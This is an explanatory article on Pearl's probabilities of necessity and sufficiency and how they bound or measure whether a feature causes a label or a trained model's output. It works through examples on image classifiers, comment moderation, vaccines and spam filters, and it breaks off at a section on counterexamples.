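# The probability of necessity and sufficiency as a test of whether a learned feature causes a model's output

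## Features, causes and the three probabilities of causation

The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) measures how strongly an outcome depends on a possible cause. It is the probability that the outcome would occur if the cause were present and would not occur if the cause were absent. *Probabilities of causation*, a 1999 paper by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, defined PNS along with the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS). Pearl had in mind applications to diseases and lawsuits. Since 2021, machine learning researchers have also used PNS to distinguish the properties of an input that cause an answer from those that merely occur alongside it.

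The simplest case is a picture classifier. Developers collect photographs, ask human annotators to mark each one "dog" or "not dog", and train a neural network to reproduce the marks. Most of the dogs in the collection stand on grass, and most of the other pictures have no grass. A dog's face and a patch of grass therefore both predict "dog", but only the face causes annotators to write it. The example comes from *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2022), which extended Pearl's measures to learned features. Wang's slides on the same project, *Representation Learning*, showed a network that had learned to use the grass. It scored well on held-out pictures from the same collection but very poorly on test pictures in which dogs and grass no longer went together.

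### Features, interventions and counterfactuals

A feature is a property of an input or a quantity that a model computes from the input. It can be treated as present or absent, or as having a value. The dog's face and the grass are both features. A feature need not mean anything to a person. For example, one of Wang and Jordan's toy features equals 1 when the product of pixels 125 and 38 is below 0.01. A representation is the set of features that a model computes from an input and uses to make its prediction. The label is the answer recorded in the data, here the annotator's mark. The output is what the model returns.

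Asking what causes what requires a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that each give one variable's value in terms of its causes and random background factors. In Wang and Jordan's model of labelled pictures, unobserved background factors, which they call the design of the image, produce the pixels, and the pixels produce the label. The design includes where the photographer stood and what was in front of the camera, and it is the reason dogs and grass appear together. Because the annotators work from the picture alone, nothing outside the picture that influences it also influences the label directly.

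An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable to a value from outside and overrides whatever normally determines it. In the equations, Pearl deletes the line for that variable and writes in a constant. Doing differs from seeing. Someone who finds grass in a photograph has some reason to expect a dog, since people photograph dogs in parks. Someone who pastes grass into a photograph has learned nothing about dogs. (Grass is a pattern in the pixels and has no switch of its own, so setting it means changing pixels. Wang and Jordan hold the design fixed while they do so, and the difficulties of that step belong with estimation.)

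A counterfactual question, such as what would have happened in this same picture if the grass had been missing, is about one particular case. Pearl answers such questions in three steps.

1. Use what is known about the case to update beliefs about its background factors. The picture shows a spaniel on a lawn and the annotator wrote "dog".
2. Change the model by intervention. Take away the lawn.
3. Work out the outcome from the changed equations, with the updated background factors. The spaniel is still there, and the annotator still writes "dog".

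The first step can change the answer, though it often makes little difference and so is easy to overlook. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, shows this with a room, a match and a fire. Suppose that if a fair coin lands heads, the room contains oxygen and somebody strikes a match, and if it lands tails, neither is true. An experimenter who strikes a match regardless of the coin gets a fire half the time. Now take a room in which nobody struck a match and nothing burned. The coin must have landed tails, so the room has no oxygen and a match would not have started a fire. The probability of a fire is therefore one half under the intervention, but the counterfactual probability for this room is zero.

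### Necessity, sufficiency and both at once

Let X be 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and let Y be 1 when the outcome occurs and 0 when it does not. The vertical bar means "given that". Pearl's three definitions are then:

- PN = P(Y would be 0 had X been 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)
- PS = P(Y would be 1 had X been 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)
- PNS = P(Y would be 1 if X were set to 1, and Y would be 0 if X were set to 0)

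The probability of necessity (PN) is the proportion of cases with both the feature and the outcome in which the outcome would not occur without the feature. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the proportion of cases with neither in which adding the feature would produce the outcome. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the proportion of all cases in which the outcome would occur with the feature and would not occur without it.

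In an invented example, annotators label 50 of 100 pictures "dog". Of these, 40 show the dog's face and 10 show a dog from behind. The other 50 pictures show no dog. The feature is the face, and the outcome is the label. If the face were painted out of the 40 pictures that have one, 30 would lose the label and 10 would keep it because the rest of the body is still recognizable as a dog's. So PN is 30/40, or 0.75. If a dog's face were added to each of the 50 pictures without a dog, the annotators would label all of them "dog", so PS is 1. Altogether, 80 of the 100 pictures would have the label with a face and lack it without one, so PNS is 0.8. The remaining 20 would have the label either way.

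The same answer follows from an identity that Pearl proved for any causal model of this kind:

PNS = P(X = 1, Y = 1) · PN + P(X = 0, Y = 0) · PS

Here PNS is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. A responder is a case that would have the outcome with the feature and lack it without the feature. Setting a feature to the value it already has changes nothing, so a responder that has the feature must also have the outcome, and one that lacks the feature must lack the outcome. PN is the share of responders among cases with both the feature and the outcome, and PS is their share among cases with neither. Every responder is in one of these two groups, so PNS is the sum of the two shares, each weighted by how common its group is. PN and PS can therefore both be 1 while PNS is lower, if many cases are outside both groups.

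Necessity and sufficiency are worth measuring separately, even though PNS combines them, because a feature can score high on one and low on the other. In Pearl's fire example, oxygen and the match are equally necessary, because removing either one prevents the fire. But striking a match in an ordinary room will very probably start a fire, whereas supplying oxygen to a room that lacks it will start one only in the rare event that somebody is striking a match. The match therefore has a high PS and oxygen a low one, which fits the ordinary habit of blaming the match. Similarly, enough light to see by is necessary for a picture to get the label "dog", but brightening a dark photograph of an empty street does not produce that label.

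The opposite failure is redundancy. Wang and Jordan consider the combined feature "dog's face and four legs". Adding it to a picture is enough to produce the label "dog", so its PS is high. But if one leg is moved out of the frame, the combination is gone and the annotator will still write "dog", so its PN is low. They therefore use PS to measure whether a representation is "non-spurious" and PN to measure whether it is "efficient", meaning that it has no unnecessary features. They also extend all three definitions to representations with many dimensions.

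Epidemiologists and courts used the idea of necessity long before machine learning researchers did. Epidemiologists commonly ask how likely it is that a given case of disease would not have occurred without the exposure, and PN is that probability. PN also corresponds to the civil-law test of whether the defendant's action was "more probable than not" the cause of the damage. A health official can use PS to assess what an exposure would do to people who are still healthy and unexposed.

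PN and PS can differ greatly. Pearl gives an example using data on children in southern Utah and fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada. Leukaemia killed 30 of 69,160 children with high exposure and 16 of 59,026 with low exposure. Under assumptions that need separate justification, PN is about 37.5% and PS is about 1.6 in ten thousand. The fallout would then account for more than a third of the leukaemia deaths among highly exposed children, but high exposure would have killed almost none of the surviving children who had low exposure.

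### Two outcomes: the label and the output

In these definitions, Y can be either the label or the model's output, and everything that follows depends on keeping the two apart. Whether grass causes the label is a question about annotators, while whether it causes the output is a question about one trained model. Much of the literature conflates these questions.

Suppose that, among the 100 pictures, grass appears in 45 of the 50 labelled "dog" and in 5 of the 50 others. Removing the grass from the first 45 would not change the label an annotator gives, and neither would adding grass to the 45 pictures that have neither grass nor a dog. Grass therefore has a PN, a PS and a PNS of zero for the label. (With real annotators the values would be near zero, since someone might mistake a blurred shape on a lawn for a dog.) Now suppose that developers have trained two classifiers on these pictures.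 The face classifier returns "dog" exactly when a dog's face is present, and the grass classifier does so exactly when grass is present.

| Classifier | Feature | PNS for the label | PNS for the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face classifier | Dog's face | 0.8 | 1 |
| Face classifier | Grass | 0 | 0 |
| Grass classifier | Dog's face | 0.8 | 0 |
| Grass classifier | Grass | 0 | 1 |

The label column is the same for both classifiers because training a model does not change what annotators do. Grass predicts the label in the training data but does not cause it, so it is a spurious feature in this collection. Only the output column shows whether a given model relies on grass. People tend to forget the third row, which shows that a feature can cause the label but have no effect on a model that was supposed to learn it.

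Karimi (2026), in *Position*, distinguishes the structural causal model of the world from that of the trained network, whose variables are the network's layers and outputs. Why most successful applicants are male is a question about the first model, while questions about the network's internal workings concern the second. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, explicitly set real-world mechanisms aside, treat the inputs as causes that have no causes of their own, and define PNS for the behaviour of a fixed predictor. A high score in their sense therefore describes the predictor and gives no information about those real-world mechanisms.

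Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business-research papers that used SHAP or LIME, two popular tools for scoring how much each feature contributes to a model's prediction. About 42.5% of the papers used those scores as evidence about the data themselves, for example about what customers prefer. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, object that the change in a prediction when one changes a feature is "inherently association" with respect to the real outcome. It indicates a direct cause of the outcome only under further conditions, and unobserved features limit where those conditions apply.

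Whether a feature causes the label depends on how the label was produced. Wang and Jordan consider only labels that annotators give after viewing the picture, so the picture comes first. Many datasets are labelled differently. For example, a chest X-ray may be labelled with the result of a later biopsy. Drawing a shadow onto the film might change a radiologist's note, but it cannot change the biopsy result, because the tumour caused the shadow. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) points out that a model may predict very well from such effects of its target. The features it uses would still have a PNS of zero for the label.

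The output question is easier in one important respect, because a tester can observe the same case under both of the incompatible conditions that PNS compares. Nobody can observe one child both with and without the fallout, but a classifier that always gives the same output for the same input can process a picture twice, once with the grass and once without. For the label, the tester would have to show edited pictures to annotators, and an annotator who has already seen the original can no longer judge the copy without bias.

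### Why correlation and accuracy do not settle either question

Correlations and accuracy scores are measured on pictures as the photographers took them. PNS depends on what would happen if those pictures were changed, so correlations and accuracy scores don't determine it.

A feature can correlate strongly with an output even when its PNS is zero. Grass correlates with the label without causing it, and it can correlate with a classifier's output in the same way. If 36 of the 40 pictures with a dog's face also show grass, the face classifier returns "dog" for 72% of the pictures with grass and 8% of those without, although its rule does not use grass. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) give a real example in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but left out body mass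 index. A version of SHAP that follows the correlations in the data still gave body mass index a share of the credit, although changing a person's recorded index could not have changed the prediction, since the model never received it. They consider this version useful to someone who wants leads about the world, such as a biologist choosing genes for further tests, but misleading to a loan applicant who wants to know what would change the bank's decision.

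Correlation can also be absent when the dependence is complete. Pearl's example is a bet on a fair coin. Players win half the time whether they call heads or tails, so the call and the win are uncorrelated. Yet anyone who called heads and won would have lost by calling tails, so PN is 1, and anyone who called tails and lost would have won by calling heads, so PS is also 1. PNS is one half. A crooked bookmaker who ignored the call and paid out at random would produce the same statistics, but all three probabilities would be zero. Even a controlled experiment on the calls could not distinguish the two games, so telling them apart requires knowing the rule that determines the payout.

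Accuracy does not distinguish the two classifiers either. In the invented collection, the face classifier misses the 10 dogs seen from behind and gets 90% right. The grass classifier misses 5 dogs that are not on grass, wrongly accepts 5 pictures of grass without a dog, and also gets 90% right. Testing on held-out pictures from the same source would not separate them. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues also found, in simulated data with known ground truth, that models of nearly identical accuracy could yield markedly different explanations. High accuracy was necessary but not enough for an explanation to match the true relationships.

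Data in which the correlation has changed separates the two classifiers. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports results on Waterbirds, a standard dataset that pastes waterbirds and landbirds onto scenes of water or land. Of its 4,795 training pictures, 4,555 match the bird to its usual scenery, so a rule that used only the scenery would get 95% of them right. A network with ordinary training reached 93.6% accuracy on the test pictures overall but 74.9% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and scene, so it relied on scenery a good deal more than its overall accuracy suggested. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the 240 mismatched pictures from training, accuracy fell to 68.4% overall and 33.4% on the worst combination.

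Such drops do not always measure reliance, however. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tested CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on a benchmark that divides animal photographs into an easy and a hard set to expose dependence on backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard one. Agarwal and colleagues then masked groups of image patches to find which regions drove each prediction. The share of errors they traced to the background was similar in the two sets, at 6.23% and 7.26%, and most of the failures were confusions between similar animals. CLIP mistook a jaguar for a cheetah even though its prediction relied on the animal, and it correctly identified a water ouzel, a bird of fast streams, by relying on the water.

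## What data can establish: bounds and exact values

PNS compares two outcomes in the same case, one with the feature and one without it. Nobody can observe both for a patient or an annotator's label. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) points out that, as a result, nobody can draw samples from the joint probability distribution of the two outcomes, even if that distribution exists.

Even experiments can't determine PNS exactly without a further assumption. By adding swear words to some randomly chosen online comments and deleting them from others, an experimenter can learn how often a website's moderators mark each kind as offensive. But the two rates come from different comments, while PNS is the probability that the same comment would be marked offensive with swear words and not marked without them. In *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, Shpitser and Pearl (2012) worked out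 which counterfactual probabilities follow from the results of all possible experiments, and PNS is not among them.

Data can still rule out many values of PNS, and sometimes nearly all of them.

### Eight unknown shares

The symbol x means the feature is present and x' means it is absent, while y means the outcome occurs and y' means it does not. P(x, y) is the share of cases with both the feature and the outcome when nobody intervenes. A subscript marks an intervention, so P(y_x) is the probability that the outcome would occur if somebody made the feature present, and P(y'_x') is the probability that it would not occur if somebody made the feature absent.

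Every case then belongs to one of four types, and PNS is the share of responders.

| Type | Outcome with the feature | Outcome without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Responder | Yes | No |
| Always | Yes | Yes |
| Never | No | No |
| Reverser | No | Yes |

In *Probabilities of Causation: Bounds and Identification* (2000), Jin Tian and Pearl split each type according to whether the case actually has the feature. This gives eight groups whose shares are unknown. Data constrain those shares as follows.

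- No share is negative, and the eight add up to 1.
- Observation supplies P(x, y), P(x, y') and P(x', y), each of which is the sum of two unknowns. A case with both the feature and the outcome, for example, must be a responder or an "always" case.
- Experiments supply P(y_x), which is the total share of responders and "always" cases, and P(y_x'), which is the total share of "always" cases and reversers.

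Finding the smallest and largest shares of responders that satisfy these constraints is a linear programme, a standard problem that computers can solve exactly. Tian and Pearl used software that returns the answer as a formula. Their bounds are sharp, meaning that for each end of the interval, some causal model fits all the data and has exactly that PNS, so no statistical method can narrow the interval without further information.

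### The bounds

With experiments alone, the result is:

max[0, P(y_x) − P(y_x')] ≤ PNS ≤ min[P(y_x), P(y'_x')]

The lower bound takes only a few lines to derive. Let R, A and V be the total shares of responders, "always" cases and reversers. Then:

- P(y_x) = R + A
- P(y_x') = A + V
- R = P(y_x) − P(y_x') + V

*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki and Cai, 2012) uses this identity. Because V cannot be negative, R is at least P(y_x) − P(y_x'). That difference is the average causal effect, which an ordinary randomized trial estimates. PNS is therefore the average effect plus the share of reversers, which a trial does not reveal. PNS is also at most the smaller of P(y_x) and 1 − P(y_x'), because every responder would have the outcome with the feature and lack it without the feature.

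With observational data as well, the experimental limits still hold, and Tian and Pearl's programme adds two lower limits and two upper ones:

- PNS is at least P(y) − P(y_x').
- PNS is at least P(y_x) − P(y).
- PNS is at most P(x, y) + P(x', y').
- PNS is at most the average causal effect plus P(x, y') + P(x', y).

The last upper limit comes from a cap on reversers. A reverser has exactly one of the feature and the outcome, so reversers make up at most P(x, y') + P(x', y) of all cases. The two extra lower limits are the parts of the average effect that come from cases with the feature, P(y) − P(y_x'), and from cases without it, P(y_x) − P(y). If one part is negative, the other is larger than the average effect and gives a better lower bound.

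The corresponding bounds for the companion measures are:

- max[0, (P(y) − P(y_x')) / P(x, y)] ≤ PN ≤ min[1, (P(y'_x') − P(x', y')) / P(x, y)]
- max[0, (P(y_x) − P(y)) / P(x', y')] ≤ PS ≤ min[1, (P(y_x) − P(x, y)) / P(x', y')]

In an invented set of 100 comments, 50 contained a swear word, and moderators marked 45 of these as offensive and 5 as acceptable. Of the 50 without one, they marked 10 as offensive and 40 as acceptable. In an experiment on comments from the same source, moderators marked 80% as offensive when the experimenters ensured that a swear word was present and 30% when they ensured that none was. So P(y_x) is 0.8 and P(y_x') is 0.3. From the experiment alone, PNS must lie between 0.50 and 0.70.

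To combine the two sources, let a be the number of reversers among the comments with a swear word and b the number among those without one. Reversers can exist because a swear word can make a comment less offensive, for example by turning a cold insult into banter. Given a and b, the equations determine everything else.

| Type | Comments with a swear word | Comments without one |
|---|---|---|
| Responder | 25 + a | 25 + b |
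| Always | 20 − a | 10 − b |
| Never | 5 − a | 15 − b |
| Reverser | a | b |

No entry can be negative, so a is at most 5 and b at most 10. PNS is (50 + a + b)/100, which lies between 0.50 and 0.65. PN is (25 + a)/45, between 0.56 and 0.67, and PS is (25 + b)/40, between 0.63 and 0.88. The only remaining uncertainty is which of those 15 possible reversers actually are reversers.

Neither observational nor experimental data alone restrict PN at all, but together they can sometimes determine its exact value. Tian and Pearl show this with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of every 1,000 die without it. Among patients who choose for themselves, half of whom take the drug, 2 of every 1,000 users and 28 of every 1,000 non-users die. The deaths among non-users come to 14 per 1,000 of the whole population, which equals the trial's death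 rate without the drug. This means that no user would have died without the drug, so it caused the death of every user who died, and PN is 1. A court that used only the trial data and divided the excess risk by the total risk with the drug would have estimated PN at 0.125.

Ang Li and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation: Role of Observational Data*, consider when it is worth adding observational data to an experiment. If every observational result compatible with the experiment is equally likely, the data are expected to help most when both experimental rates are near one half. In their invented vaccine trial, 53% of people stay well if vaccinated and 48% if not, which puts PNS between 0.05 and 0.52. Data on 1,500 people who chose whether to be vaccinated narrow this to between 0.33 and 0.41. In a second example, 10% of customers buy with a discount and 90% without. Li and Pearl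 expect observational data to raise the lower bound by only 0.01 there, and advise against collecting them.

They conclude from the narrower interval that the vaccine is effective. But the average effect is only 0.05, so although PNS is at least a third, the same figures imply that between 28% and 36% of people are reversers, who would stay well only if they were not vaccinated. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) recommends considering a treatment's harm rate alongside its average effect. When the cause is a feature, the share of reversers should likewise be considered alongside PNS.

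### Exogeneity and monotonicity

Exogeneity is the absence of confounding. When it holds, P(y_x) equals P(y|x), the outcome rate among cases observed to have the feature, and P(y_x') equals P(y|x'). The experimental bounds can then be computed from observational data alone.

Exogeneity fails for the comments, presumably because people who swear also write more insults. In the observational data, moderators marked 90% of the comments with a swear word and 20% of those without one as offensive. In the experiment, the figures were 80% and 30%. A researcher who had only the observational data and assumed exogeneity would put PNS between 0.70 and 0.80, an interval that does not overlap the correct one. Comparing observational and experimental data is a good test of exogeneity, but only researchers who already have the experimental data can run it.

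Tian and Pearl also define a stronger version, in which the pair of possible outcomes is jointly independent of whether the feature is present. Data cannot test this assumption. It does not change the bounds, but it makes PN equal to PNS divided by P(y|x), and PS equal to PNS divided by P(y'|x').

Monotonicity is the assumption that there are no reversers. V is then zero, and PNS equals the average causal effect. With both kinds of data, PN and PS can also be calculated exactly. For the comments, PNS would be 0.50, PN 0.56 and PS 0.63, each the lower end of its interval.

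| Data and assumptions (invented comments) | PNS | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 0 to 0.85 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Experiment | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Both | 0.50 to 0.65 | 0.56 to 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.88 |
| Both, with monotonicity | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Observation, wrongly assuming exogeneity | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.78 to 0.89 | 0.88 to 1 |

If exogeneity and monotonicity both hold, observational data give exact values for PNS and PN. PNS is P(y|x) − P(y|x'), and PN is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, P(y|x) divided by P(y|x'). For leukaemia deaths among children in southern Utah, the relative risk was 1.6, which gives the PN of 37.5% under these assumptions. Without monotonicity, 37.5% is only a lower bound, and the upper bound is 100%. Courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before holding a defendant responsible. Given exogeneity alone, such a risk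 guarantees a PN above one half, but a lower risk, such as Utah's, does not show that PN is below one half.

Data can refute monotonicity but not confirm it. If there are no reversers, P(y) must lie between P(y_x') and P(y_x). The vaccine data fail this test because only 20% of people who chose for themselves stayed well, which is below both experimental rates. The comment data pass, with 55% between 30% and 80%, but are still compatible with up to 15 reversers in 100. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) includes the absence of reversers in its list of studies a researcher might pay for, but treats it as an assumption. The cost listed is that of committing to the assumption, since no trial could measure it.

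This assumption is often reasonable for toxins, because they rarely cure people. It is much harder to defend for features of text or images, because their effects tend to depend on what surrounds them.

### What PNS adds to the average effect

Under monotonicity, PNS equals the average effect. PNS adds only an interpretation, which is that an average effect of 0.5 means the feature makes the difference in half of the cases. Anyone who assumes monotonicity could therefore report the average effect and would need counterfactuals only to calculate PN and PS. PNS differs from the average effect only when the feature causes the output in some cases and prevents it in others.

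The extreme case is a feature combined with a fair coin by "exclusive or" (XOR), as in the coin bet described earlier, so that the output is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. A more natural example is the word "not" in very short reviews, half of which call a film "good" and half "bad". If a classifier reads these correctly, inserting "not" changes the output from positive to negative for "good" and from negative to positive for "bad". Every output changes, but half are still positive, so the average effect is zero. PNS for a positive output is 0.5, the share of reviews that "not" changes from negative to positive.

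An irrelevant feature, such as a space at the end of the review, also has an average effect of zero. For both the space and the word "not", P(y_x) and P(y_x') are 0.5, so PNS must lie between 0 and 0.5. Its actual value is 0 for the space and 0.5 for "not". Observational data do not narrow these bounds if each of the four combinations of feature and output makes up a quarter of the cases. A researcher who computed only the lower bound, on which Wang and Jordan base their score for learned representations, would give both features a zero.

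The XOR example also shows a limit of PNS itself. The word "not" decides the output in every review, but PNS is only 0.5 because it leaves out the reversers, the half of the reviews in which the word removes a positive output. Measuring how often the feature affects the output requires adding the share of reversers to PNS.

### Covariates, partial diagrams and sample size

The interval for "not" is wide because nobody has recorded which adjective each review contains. Suppose an experimenter records it. Among the "bad" reviews, the rate of positive outputs is 1 with "not" and 0 without, so PNS is exactly 1. Among the "good" reviews, PNS is exactly 0. The overall PNS is the average of the two, 0.5, so the interval shrinks to a single point without any assumption about reversers.

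This is an extreme case of Kuroki and Cai's result that computing the bounds separately within groups and then averaging them never widens the interval. The variable that defines the groups may affect only the outcome, as the adjective does here, so it need not be a confounder. However, adjusting for more variables does not always improve estimation. In simulations with 500 cases, where monotonicity makes PNS exact, the estimated PNS had a variance of 0.0019 after adjusting for a variable close to the outcome and 0.0029 after adjusting for one close to the feature.

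Researchers seldom know the whole causal diagram, which shows every relevant variable and how the variables affect one another. Xie and Li (*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, 2026) therefore add whatever is known to Tian and Pearl's programme as further constraints. They can use any covariate that the feature does not affect, and data on different covariates can be collected separately. They simulated 1,000 distributions for each set-up and compared the average width of the PNS interval.

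| Extra information | Tian and Pearl | Best earlier method | Xie and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| One covariate | 0.214 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Six covariates, recorded separately | 0.397 | 0.325 | 0.317 |
| One confounder and one mediator | 0.283 | 0.242 | 0.231 |

Using the covariates narrows the interval by about a fifth, which is a useful gain, but with six covariates the best single one provided nearly all of it. A mediator, which is a variable through which the feature affects the outcome, also makes the programme nonlinear, and Xie and Li warn that a solver may then settle on a local optimum. This would be a serious fault, because a solver that misses the true maximum reports an interval that is too narrow and may exclude the true PNS.

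All of these intervals assume exact rates, but real data give only estimates. Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, calculate how many cases are enough to estimate the ends of the PNS interval to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. With equal amounts of each kind of data, 1,921 experimental and 1,921 observational cases are enough in the worst case. The figure in an earlier analysis was 6,147 of each. If observational data are plentiful, the number of experimental cases needed falls towards 1,537.

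In their simulations, the average error fell below 0.05 with fewer than 300 cases, and they suggest that 500 may be enough in practice. That figure needs some caution because they average the signed difference between the estimated and true bounds, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel. They also report that single estimates still varied a good deal at 481 cases. A larger sample would not narrow the interval between the true bounds. Even a million comments could only show that the PNS of the swear words is between 0.50 and 0.65.

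### Why a model differs from a patient

The discussion so far applies to any outcome, such as a death, a purchase or a moderator's label. When the outcome is a trained model's output, the central difficulty largely disappears, because a tester can run the model twice.

Shpitser and Pearl define the probability of a joint counterfactual as the total probability of the background states in which all of its parts hold. In a patient, the background state includes genes, habits and last night's sleep, and nobody can restore it for a second attempt. A model's background state is the rest of the input together with any random numbers that the program draws. A tester can save both. Estimating PNS for the output is then a matter of counting:

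1. Draw a sample of inputs.
2. Run the model on each input with the feature present, and again with the feature absent, using the same random seed.
3. Count the inputs for which the outcome occurs in the run with the feature and not in the run without it.

The proportion estimates PNS directly, without bounds or an assumption of monotonicity. For the classifier of short reviews, it would be about 0.5 for "not" and exactly 0 for the stray space. A tester can also calculate the share of reversers from the same runs. By the same worst-case calculation that gave 1,921, estimating PNS to within 0.05 takes about 385 inputs, each run twice.

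*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls a counterfactual distribution realizable if available physical operations can produce samples from it that preserve the dependence between counterfactuals in the same case. With patients, the available operations are observing and randomizing. A saved program can also be restarted from the same state, which is the operation PNS requires.

In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), the statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn reject any use of joint counterfactuals. They call Pearl's approach to treatment decisions "dangerously misguided" because it gives weight to outcomes under the treatment that the patient did not receive, which nobody can observe. Those who use joint counterfactuals for patients usually assume that each person has a fixed outcome under each treatment. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's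 Causal Hierarchy* makes this assumption explicitly and describes it mainly as a device for reasoning, whereas Dawid regards the outcome as random.

The objection still largely applies to labels. A moderator might judge the same comment differently at different times of day, and if so, it is unclear whether there is any fact about what the moderator would have said. The bounds on PNS are valid only if we assume there is one. The objection does not apply to the output of a deterministic model, because the program determines each outcome and the tester has observed both.

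Many language models are not deterministic in ordinary use because they draw each word or word fragment at random, using probabilities they compute for every possible choice. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) notes that everyone agrees rerunning a deterministic model gives the counterfactual. With random draws, the counterfactual depends on how the original run and the rerun share their randomness.

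Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.6 when the feature is in the prompt and 0.4 when it is not.

- If each run makes a fresh draw, "yes" with the feature and "no" without it occur together with probability 0.6 × 0.6, so PNS is 0.36.
- If both runs use one random number between 0 and 1 and answer "yes" when it is below the probability of "yes", the answers differ only when the number lies between 0.4 and 0.6. PNS is 0.2.
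- If the program instead lists the likelier answer first, and gives that answer when the number is below its probability, a number below 0.6 produces "yes" with the feature and "no" without it. PNS is 0.6.

A user who saw only the answers could not tell these programs apart, even though their PNS values span Tian and Pearl's entire experimental interval. Using the same seed makes PNS observable, but the result then partly reflects the sampling code.

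Beckers favours fresh draws as the general meaning of a counterfactual, because a language model is meant to draw each word at random, whatever the sampling code. Other researchers share random noise of a kind called Gumbel noise between the runs. With two possible answers, this gives 0.2, the same as the single shared number. Beckers objects that sharing noise this way biases counterfactual outputs towards the original one, which is useful for some purposes but unhelpful for finding changes that would alter the output.

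Fresh draws have a worse defect when used to test features, because a model that answers "yes" half the time whatever the prompt contains will give every irrelevant feature a PNS of 0.25. Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, make a similar independence assumption to get single values from causal models that specify only probabilities. They consider it appropriate when the variables that determine the outcome are observable, and warn that it can fail when a hidden factor affects the outcome under both settings. A tester can avoid the problem by scoring the model's most probable answer, which requires no draw, or by reporting the two probabilities for each input.

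The tester must also choose how to set the feature when rerunning the model. To remove a swear word from a comment, the tester can delete it, replace it with a milder word or print asterisks, and the model may respond differently to each. Similarly, grass in an image can be replaced with pavement, snow or a grey patch. Each choice defines a different "absent" condition and therefore a different PNS, which the tester can then measure as precisely as desired.

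### More than two values

Many models choose among more than two outputs, and many features have more than two values. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (Li and Pearl, 2022) derives bounds for any combination of counterfactual outcomes, building recursively from shorter combinations. In its main example, a cancer patient wants to know the probability that surgery would kill him, chemotherapy would change nothing and radiation would cure him. In an invented experiment, these results occur in 71%, 61% and 63% of patients respectively, so the combination might seem likely.

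The experiment alone allows anything from 0 to 61%, and separate rates reveal even less about longer combinations. Observational data on 900 patients who chose their own treatment rule out most of that range. A patient who chose surgery can fit the description only if they died, and 7 did. Likewise, only the 10 chemotherapy patients who were unchanged and the 72 radiation patients who were cured can fit it. At most 89 of the 900 patients can therefore fit, so the probability is no higher than about 10%.

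For continuous outcomes, Kawakami, Kuroki and Tian (2024), in *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous and Vector Variables*, define PNS by a threshold. For a threshold y and two values of the feature, x0 and x1, it is the probability that the outcome would be below y with x0 and at or above y with x1. Blood sugar at two doses of insulin is their example, and a classifier's score before it becomes a yes or a no would be another. Their version of monotonicity says that, for any two values and any threshold, a change from one value to the other moves cases across the threshold in one direction only. Given that assumption, exogeneity and a mild condition on the distributions, they prove that:

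PNS = max[P(Y < y | X = x0) − P(Y < y | X = x1), 0]

The choice of threshold can affect PNS more than the size of the feature's effect does. If adding grass raises a classifier's score for "dog" from 0.49 to 0.51 in every picture, PNS is 1 at a threshold of 0.5. If adding grass instead raises the score from 0.55 to 0.95 in every picture, PNS at that threshold is 0, although the effect is twenty times as large. At a threshold of 0.9, PNS is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

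*Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) generalizes PN to continuous outcomes without losing information by reducing them to a few categories. Exact values again generally can't be determined, and the bounds under the usual assumptions are often very wide. The paper narrows them using a single number for how strongly the outcomes with and without the cause are related. Even assuming only that cases with a high outcome under one condition tend to have a high outcome under the other can tighten the bounds substantially. When the outcome is a model's score, a tester can check that assumption by running the same inputs under both conditions.

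## Counterexamples: where the probabilities and causal judgement disagree

All the rules are known in each case below, so PN, PS and PNS can be calculated exactly, without bounds or sampling error. If the results still conflict with a sound judgement about what caused an outcome, the fault must lie in the measure or in how people interpret it, rather than in the data.

### Redundancy, conjunction and suppression

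Three invented spam filters process the same emails. Half of the emails contain a suspicious link, 20% request money, and half come from someone in the user's address book. The three features occur independently.

- The "either" filter flags an email that has a link or requests money.
- The "both" filter flags an email only if it has a link and requests money.
- The "unless" filter flags an email that requests money, unless the sender is in the address book.

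By Pearl's definitions, with "flagged" as the outcome, the scores are:

| Filter | Feature | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Link | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Both | Link | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Unless | Known sender | Undefined | 0 | 0 |

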